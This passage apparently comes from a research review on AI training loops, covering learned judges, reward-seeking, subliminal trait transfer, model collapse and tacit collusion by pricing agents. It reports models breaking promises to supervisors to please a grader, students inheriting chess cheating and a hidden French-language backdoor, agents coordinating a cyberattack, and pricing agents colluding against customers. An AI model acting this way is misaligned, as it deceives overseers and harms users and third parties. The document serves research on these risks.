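Without the anchor, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench but scored below the original model on the other three tests. Some of that drop came from the imitation training that preceded all the reinforcement learning. But compared with the model after imitation training, the unanchored version still scored lower on all three tests, while the anchored version scored higher on all three. Testing only on HealthBench would have shown little difference between the two versions.

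The fixed reference rubrics had a similar effect to removing the anchor, so the human-written rubrics helped much more as a constraint on a learning judge than as the judge's only criteria. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge in both training and evaluation. The gaps on the tests outside HealthBench are large, but they might differ in another run.

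### Rewarding a judge for outcomes or useful advice

ARCO has the firmest anchor of the five systems. Its agent searches for documents to answer questions that require several facts, and the outcome is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The rubric model writes three criteria for each step and scores the step against them. Training penalizes it by

(sum of the step scores − real outcome)²

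If the judge gives three steps scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. A judge that keeps giving high scores to a shortcut that produces wrong answers is therefore penalised. But scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 also add up to 1 and would get the same penalty, so the penalty constrains the total but doesn't determine which step deserves the credit.

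On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, the agent got 42.8% exactly right with ARCO, 41.0% with the best competing method and 35.4% before reinforcement learning. The score fell to 38.0% when three fixed criteria replaced the generated ones, and to 39.8% when the written criteria were removed. ARCO's lead over the best competitor is nine of the 500 test questions, though ARCO also led by this measure in the other five combinations of model and dataset. The comparison with fixed criteria doesn't isolate the effect of co-training, because it changes what the rubrics can express as well as whether they adapt.

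For creative writing there are no known answers. Kim and colleagues instead had a frozen copy of gpt-oss-120b rate each piece of advice from 1 to 10, considering whether it identified a real weakness, whether the writing model followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. They then trained the writing model to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. These are its scores on WritingBench, a test of writing, with different critics:

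| | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 72.33 |
| **Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic** | 75.41 |
| **Critic rewarded for how good its advice looks** | 75.18 |
| **Critic rewarded for better revisions** | 75.63 |
| **Critic rewarded for the full rating** | 75.96 |
| **Full rating, critic and writer trained in turn** | 76.72 |

Rewarding a critic only for better revisions can give it credit for changes that the writer would have made anyway. In a separate test without further training of the writer, the content of the advice did matter. The right advice raised the score by 2.78, compared with 0.97 for revising with no advice and 0.55 for advice meant for a different text.

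If the fixed judge favours polish, however, the critic can learn to recommend polish and the writer to supply it. Kim and colleagues tested for this by having Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different developer than the training judge, pick the best candidate for each prompt. It agreed with the training judge on 89.5% of prompts, which rules out quirks of one judge but not tastes that language models share. Human evaluators also compared texts for 50 prompts. They preferred the version in which the writer and critic were trained in turn over the version with a critic trained only once, by 36 to 5 with 8 ties. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that co-training improved the writing itself. Training lasted only three rounds, so the results show little about what longer training would produce.

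### Loops with nothing outside them

In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, the judge earns full reward for giving exactly one score in the required format, whether or not the score is correct. The proposer earns reward for well-formed questions that the solver fails, and the solver earns reward for answers that the judge rates highly. In the best version, the proposer started from 967 real questions without answers.

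The 3-billion-parameter model still improved, from an average of 55.33% to 59.87% on 22 benchmarks. It reached only 57.24% when the judge was not trained, and 56.15% when the judge did not screen the proposer's questions. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty could earn high rewards by asking impossible questions, so the screening keeps useless questions out of the solver's training data.

Another ablation, which removed the format reward and scored 59.44%, casts doubt on how precise these figures are. The judge is rewarded only for format, so this change should also leave it untrained, unless the ablation kept its reward. The two versions still differ by 2.2 points, which suggests that differences of about this size could be chance.

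The three roles can also drift together. When the prompts were poorly chosen, the proposer sometimes generated only open-ended writing tasks, and the model then did worse on most benchmarks.

Another way to train a model without reference answers is majority voting. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer, called a *pseudo-label*, as correct. This helps when the most common answer is right, which is why voting can work at first. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote. Training then makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote more easily.

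*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found that training on majority votes collapsed, and that bias from the model's own current policy explained the failure better than random noise did. A model's bias feeds back into its next labels, while random errors would differ from round to round. The collapse came mainly from changes to the final answers, and the reasoning changed more slowly. Versions that added a separate model to score the reasoning also collapsed quickly. A method that masks the answer during training remained stable for ten passes through the data and performed close to a version trained on true answers, so this kind of collapse can be prevented without an external anchor.

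*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces training collapse to what different problems share inside a network. Making an answer more likely on one problem can make it more likely on all of them, pushing the whole set towards the same answer. In one network designed to remove this effect, the researchers added it back in controlled amounts and measured how often training collapsed. Errors in pseudo-labels can therefore spread between problems as well as grow over time.

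### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge may also prefer answers because of who wrote them. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own text. In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues found that judges also favoured models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model.

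A judge that favours writing like its own can make self-improvement look better than it is. If the judge and the model it trains come from the same family, the model can gain reward by writing more like the judge. Ding and colleagues warn that training both from one network may amplify shared biases, though they don't measure the effect.

Known answers limit the problem of models favouring their own family. In ARCO, a Llama agent scored 37.2% with a Qwen rubric model and 36.4% with a Llama one. A Qwen agent scored 42.8% with the Qwen rubric model and 41.4% with the Llama one. Both agents did better with the Qwen rubric model, so its quality seems to have mattered more than whether it came from the agent's own family.

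### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning to exploit a particular judge, a model could learn the general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

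Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. The documents had to cover users as well, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. Putting the claims in the prompt instead would be unreliable, because capable models may treat them as a test.

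The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't just absorbing the documents better.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish one task, a model had to break a promise to its supervisor not to use a certain tool. The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often models broke it:

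| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the experiment didn't make it more dishonest. It showed that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test based on falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

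To validate the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and checked whether the measurement identified that party. It usually did, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please the user. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

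The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have had side effects, and a model that shows no gap might not have absorbed the documents. The automatic grader was imagined, so the study doesn't test what happens when a real judge learns alongside the model.

If reward-seeking carries over to that setting, it would make the bad equilibrium easier to reach, because a model that follows its grader's preferences will keep following them as they shift from substance to surface. An anchored judge raises the same concern because it is also a model trained to earn reward. It may learn to be accurate only on tasks that appear to be checked, so the developer has to make checked and unchecked tasks look alike to the judge.

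## When one model's outputs are another's training data

A judge affects another model only through its scores, but when a model's outputs become training data, the next model learns to imitate them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The next model can then pick up habits that nobody scored along with the skills the developer wanted, an effect called *trait transmission*.

Developers deliberately train one model on another's outputs when they distil a teacher into a student, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, list other routes: developers have models write large synthetic datasets,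 refine models on their own outputs, and train a raw model on text from its chat version. Developers can also train on model outputs by accident, because text gathered from the web includes more and more of them.

### What filters let through

Developers usually filter this data, but a filter based on reward checks only what the reward measures. Suppose a teacher solves 70% of its maths problems, and flatters the user in 25% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. Flattery then appears in 20.5% of all its solutions, and keeping only the correct ones raises that to 25%.

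Content filters remove outputs that visibly show an unwanted trait, but they can miss faint traces. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) study phantom transfer, which Andrew Draganov and colleagues introduced. For example, a teacher model instructed to favour Catholicism answers ordinary requests. Fixed rules and an AI judge told the target then remove every answer that seems to refer to Catholicism. Student models trained on the remaining answers still come to favour it.

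This is partly because the judge missed some religious language. About one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When Feng and colleagues filtered with a different judge, in a single run, students still named Catholicism, but about half as often.

Filtering the text also does not change the teacher's probabilities. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) screened the text for bears and related words during on-policy distillation from a teacher that favoured bears. The teacher's probabilities still covered animal names, and the student learned the preference. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

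Filtering can even introduce a trait. In logit-linear selection, a method by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model chooses training examples from an existing dataset. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The model scores it by how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", favours the preferred answer:

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

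If the instruction makes the preferred answer 20% more likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged, w is log 1.2, or about 0.18. A student trained on the highest-scoring examples can start to favour owls, even though the owl-loving model wrote none of the text. A developer who uses one model to select another's training data therefore risks passing on the selecting model's preferences.

### A preference in lists of numbers

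In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction gives the teacher a trait, such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
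3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23–38% of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but appeared for only some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen. In the best configuration with Qwen's usual system prompt, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

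The usual control is a second student trained on numbers from the same model without the trait. If only the first student acquires the trait, training on numbers in general can't be the cause. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal. But the order sometimes matters less. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, small Pythia models kept 40–92% of the transfer, while OLMo models kept only 5–36%.

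The trait can be harmful. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. The teacher first takes a small training step to reduce some *loss*, the number that training lowers. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, that step can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the same loss.

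A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights move by εd, where d is the direction that reduces its loss fastest and ε is small. On some input, its output then changes by about εJd, where J records how the output depends on each weight. A student that learns to match this output by reducing the squared error moves its weights by ηεJᵀJd, where η is its step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's direction is

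d · (ηεJᵀJd) = ηε‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The student moves partly in that direction unless the teacher's change didn't affect the output on that input. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, find the same structure in a network that has one set of outputs for its task and another for the student to imitate.

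For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v. Its love of cats depends on u, and its number output is u + v. Training the teacher to love cats raises u by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student with the same starting point matches that output by raising u and v by 0.5 each, so it acquires half the teacher's preference. In a model with a different starting point, the number output might be v − u. Raising that output by 1 lowers u by 0.5, so this student would come to like cats less.

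The theorem doesn't specify the size of the effect and covers only small steps near the starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change. In a small test, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) trained a student to imitate only a digit-reading network's auxiliary outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student read digits with 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its steps pointed towards better digit reading 78% of the time, but on average only very slightly.

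The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in most of the number experiments the teacher is only given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. The instruction acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Other models represent the same concepts differently, so a vector from one model usually has little meaning in another.

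Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters by varying what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many of their Pythia students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 97% | 35.3 points |
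| **Starting weights, but not the order of training data** | 47% | 6.0 points |
| **Order of training data, but not starting weights** | 16% | 1.9 points |
| **Neither** | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the last row, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is far weaker without one. Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

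### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is the dimension they share. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In June 2026 Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank training. With 10,000 examples, transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for owls, eagles and wolves. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, but took this as part of how subliminal learning works.

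Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was trained and tested with the same system prompt, which introduces it as Qwen. When the researchers left the system prompt empty in the test, the rate fell to 12.9%. Applying the LoRA correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared restored most of the effect for the animals they tested.

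In a November reply, Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for all ranks, although low ranks need larger updates. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. But a student fully fine-tuned on a million examples from an owl-loving teacher named owls 86% of the time.

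Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple way to account for the teacher's numbers. A student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorize them instead. Low rank and more data both make memorizing harder. Adding new examples worked better than repeating 10,000 examples 40 times. Penalizing large corrections also strengthened transfer, and at rank 128 the share of answers naming cats rose from 0% to about 80%.

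Two other groups found transfer with full fine-tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher its trait with a trained steering vector instead of an instruction, and 10,000 examples were enough for the trait to transfer. Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce with little data.

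The replies don't show that trait transfer is common in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they chose the rates at which students best predicted new lists from the teacher, as a developer might, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences barely did. All the data also came from one teacher with one trait, whereas a developer would often mix several sources. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service works, so the dispute over open models doesn't settle what happened in the original GPT experiments.

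### From favourite animals to cheating

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones. In one experiment, they steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board. Student models trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students.

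In another experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and none with a man's name. Behavior that depends on a hidden trigger is called a *backdoor*, and a developer who didn't know the trigger would probably miss it in testing. Both experiments trained the student on the teacher's probabilities and used LoRA. When Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment with full fine-tuning, the backdoor didn't pass to the student at any learning rate they tried, so the dispute over LoRA is unresolved for complex traits.

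Students don't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the topic of cats but mostly not the teacher's attitude towards them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

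*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training a student on each teacher's outputs changed the student's probabilities of giving 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 such tests (75.3%), at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those 678, at least one of these answers was in the same group as the favourite, such as similar colours.

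The teacher's trait still came first in the remaining 24.7% of tests, compared with the 3.3% expected from picking one of 30 answers at random. But a developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could miss a related one that grew more.

### Ten generations

Vo and colleagues studied what happens when each student model becomes the teacher for the next. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, using 90 examples each. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That copy then wrote the lists for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

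The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first generation, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value each generation. It was still falling at the end, so the experiment can't show whether it would reach zero.

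A model can also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. The researchers then took the difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt.

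The researchers chose two of these three lineages because much of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the three are not typical. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words, so little data remained after filtering, and the trait died out. Each generation also started from the original model, so changes could not build up in one set of weights.

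### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. It can happen whatever traits the teacher model has, because rare outputs can disappear by chance.

Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies it finds in 100 examples written by the previous model. A phrase that makes up 1% of the outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100 examples, and once absent it never returns. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two random outputs differ. On average it shrinks by 1% per generation, so after 200 generations only 13% of it remains. (Real models also generalize from their examples, so this exaggerates the problem.)

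If each example has a 10% chance of being fresh human text, lost phrases can return, and variety in this simple model settles at about 95% of its level in human text. Vo and colleagues cite research showing that combining real and synthetic data can also prevent collapse in practice.

Human data counters collapse by supplying what the models have lost. It may also weaken a transmitted trait by diluting the data that carries it. Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers weakened phantom transfer. Nobody has tested how much human data would stop a trait from passing down a lineage of models. Vo and colleagues leave open whether traits from several teachers would dilute or reinforce one another.

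### Records of misconduct as training data

Future models may also learn from accounts of what earlier ones did. Anderson thinks the incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack will almost certainly appear in later training data, and suggests that repeated incidents could strengthen models' tendency to form groups that coordinate like this with each generation. This is a conjecture, and Anderson doesn't expect a large effect.

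A later model could pick up the tendency in two ways. It could learn from news reports and transcripts of the incident, which a content filter can at least look for. Or it could acquire the tendency subliminally, by training on data about other subjects written by a model that was exposed to the events. Such data would be much harder to filter.

Experiments support parts of this account. The chess result shows that a tendency to cheat can pass between models through lists of numbers, and the reward-seeking research described earlier shows that training on documents about a grader can change a model's behavior. But neither experiment used records of real misconduct, and no published test shows that such records make a later model more likely to misbehave.

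The loop would grow only if each round of misconduct produced records that caused more misconduct in the next. In Vo and colleagues' lineages, the trait weakened overall, but those models learned only from numbers and nothing renewed the trait along the way. Detailed transcripts might have a stronger effect, or they might help developers train the behaviour out. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the records and one without, and compare how readily each joins other agents in breaking the rules.

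## Collusion without communication

Agents can work together against other people's interests without exchanging a message or training on one another's text. If two shops' pricing agents each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, customers pay more even though nobody has agreed to anything.

*Collusion* is coordination between agents that benefits them, by their own rewards, at the expense of a principal or a third party. It is *tacit* if the agents sustain it without any message or agreement. Three other things can look the same from outside:

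- Wanted cooperation benefits the agents and their principals without harming anyone else. The strategies can be identical, since keeping a price high is like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and undercutting is like defecting. Training that teaches agents to play tit-for-tat could therefore also teach sellers to keep prices high.
- In parallel behaviour, agents act alike for separate reasons. Two shops may raise prices because their supplier did, or two copies of one model may happen to pick the same price.
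- Failure to learn leaves prices high because no agent has discovered that undercutting would pay.

Economists often require more than high prices to call behavior collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level.

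### When high prices can last

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Customers buy from the cheaper firm and split equally if the prices match. At the monopoly price, which a single seller would choose, total profit is 1 per period. If the firms meet only once, each does better by slightly undercutting the other's price whenever it is above zero, so competition drives the price to zero and both earn nothing.

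Now suppose they meet every period. Both charge the monopoly price until one of them undercuts, and after that both price at cost forever. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth

½ + ½γ + ½γ² + … = 1 ÷ 2(1 − γ)

to each firm. Slightly undercutting earns almost 1 at once and nothing afterwards. High prices can therefore last if 1 ÷ 2(1 − γ) is at least 1, which means that γ must be at least ½.

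With n firms, each gets 1/n of the profit, and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.75 for four firms and 0.9 for ten. Adding firms makes collusion harder because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win.

The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. If it lasts k periods, an undercutting firm gains ½ now and loses ½ in each of those periods, so undercutting doesn't pay if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1. At γ = 0.95, one period of punishment is slightly too short and two are enough.

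These conditions show when high prices can last, but not whether agents will learn to charge them. Pricing at cost is also an equilibrium at any discount factor.

### Forcing an agent to undercut

The most informative test for tacit collusion starts after the agents have finished learning. The researcher freezes their policies, forces one agent to undercut the other for one period, and lets both follow their policies again. If they are colluding, the other agent cuts its price in response, the undercutting agent earns less than if it had not deviated, and prices then recover. If prices are high because the agents failed to learn, the other agent doesn't punish the undercut, and undercutting is profitable.

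Calvano and colleagues ran this test on pairs of sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The products differed slightly, so a cheaper seller took some of its rival's customers but not all. This lowers the discount factor needed for permanent punishment to sustain collusion to about 0.40, well below the sellers' 0.95. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. For each combination of learning settings, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions, usually until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

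They measured the result as a *profit gain*, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings and was 85% in the one they examined most closely. In that setting, more than 95% of forced undercuts were unprofitable, typically costing the undercutting seller 3–4% of its discounted profits. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54 in response, regardless of the size of the undercut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. After a small undercut, both sellers briefly charged even less than the undercut price, which is consistent with punishment but not with a simple drift back to the old price.

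The strongest evidence that the high prices didn't come from a failure to learn is that the same algorithm learned to price almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. Sellers without a memory can't punish, and their profit gain was only slightly above what rounding to the 15 available prices could cause. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35 had no reason to collude, and their profit gain was 16%, of which rounding could explain 12 percentage points.

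Adding sellers weakened the collusion less than one might expect, with a gain of 64% for three sellers and 56% for four. Pairing trained sellers with new partners had a larger effect. The gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A developer who briefly tests a pricing agent against an unfamiliar rival could therefore easily mistake it for one that competes.

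### Faster learners

Q-learning is slow. At a typical setting, the sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if they change prices once an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) therefore tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses neural networks, so each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, and it learns where more experimentation is worthwhile. Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers for 50,000 periods each, or just under six years of hourly prices.

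The collusion was faster but much less reliable. The average profit gain was about 30%, and most pairs earned no more than roughly Frick's benchmark for random pricing. In 36% of the forced undercuts, the seller that cut its price did not gain. Frick's abstract describes this as 36% of simulations in which high prices were *mutual best responses*, meaning that neither seller could gain by deviating. But Frick tested each seller separately, and a pair qualifies only if both sellers pass, so the share of pairs could be lower.

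An unprofitable undercut is also weak evidence of collusion by itself. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of undercuts were already unprofitable. Undercutting gains almost nothing at competitive prices, so it can be unprofitable even without punishment. The price movements in the 36% of tests where undercutting was unprofitable at the end of training are better evidence. In those tests, the other seller cut its price for one period, and both prices then climbed gradually back.

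When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically on the order of hundredths of a percent. A learner that still varies its prices at random would have trouble noticing a gain that small.

German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. Frick cites a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose by almost a third over about two years when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but barely changed when only one station did. This pattern fits tacit collusion, but without access to the software, nobody can make one station undercut another to see how the other responds.

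### Poor exploration

The main objection to these experiments is that high prices often come from poor exploration. A seller that stops experimenting too early may never learn that a lower price earns more, and one whose rival is still experimenting gets misleading results. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies showing that insufficient exploration can produce prices that look collusive. Others found that sellers price competitively when their algorithm also estimates what the prices they didn't choose would have earned.

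Frick gives the example of proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common reinforcement learning method, which reached a profit gain above 80% in only about 5,000 periods. Judged by price alone, PPO would look like the best colluder. But its sellers had not learned to punish a rival for undercutting them, and they charged high prices whatever the rival did.

The forced undercut answers the objection for most of the Q-learning sellers, because it directly checked whether deviating from their high prices would be profitable and found that it wouldn't. The check doesn't show that a firm would choose such software. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that a rival could exploit a Q-learning seller while it is still learning, which gives firms a reason to use something else. Customers pay the high price whether it results from punishment or from a mistake.

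### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when no seller threatens another and none is making an obvious mistake. In 2025 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published a proof of this for two sellers. The first uses any *no-regret* learner, meaning an algorithm that in the long run earns at least as much as it would have from the best fixed price. If the second then chooses a pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would, prices end up well above the competitive level.

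Suppose, for example, that two sellers have zero costs, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Seller B picks a price between 0 and 1 uniformly at random each period and ignores what seller A does. If A charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so A learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per period on average. B makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average. Customers therefore pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price down to zero.

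B never reacts to A, so it can't be punishing A. A is choosing its most profitable price, and B's random prices give it no reason to go below 0.5. B could earn more for a while by always charging 0.49, but A would then learn to charge less, and the price would fall.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite a proof that a stronger guarantee, no *swap regret*, prevents this. A learner has no swap regret if it couldn't have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. When two such learners compete in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale, their profits fall to almost nothing.

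Bichler and colleagues also paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. After 10 million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include an algorithm called UCB, which favours prices whose results are still uncertain. But when two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed close to a cartel's, at 93% of the distance from cost to the maximum. This may be because, as Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai suggested in 2021, two such algorithms can end up experimenting in step, so neither learns what it would earn by cutting its price alone.

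Bichler and colleagues report that PPO priced competitively in most pairings and also moved towards competitive prices when products differed. This conflicts with Frick's result for PPO. An algorithm's name is a poor guide to whether it will keep prices high, because its settings and the details of the market also matter.

### Language models as sellers

The sellers described so far started with no knowledge of markets and learned to price from reward. A language model has already been trained on text about price wars, cartels and business strategy. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent had instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit, but none to cooperate with its rival. In each of 300 periods, it saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own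 results, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and their weights didn't change.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first prompt produced higher prices and total profits close to a monopoly's. When asked directly, agents with the first prompt consistently answered that lower prices attract customers, so they didn't need the second prompt to supply that information.

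To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Planning to avoid price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, though the small effect suggests there are others.

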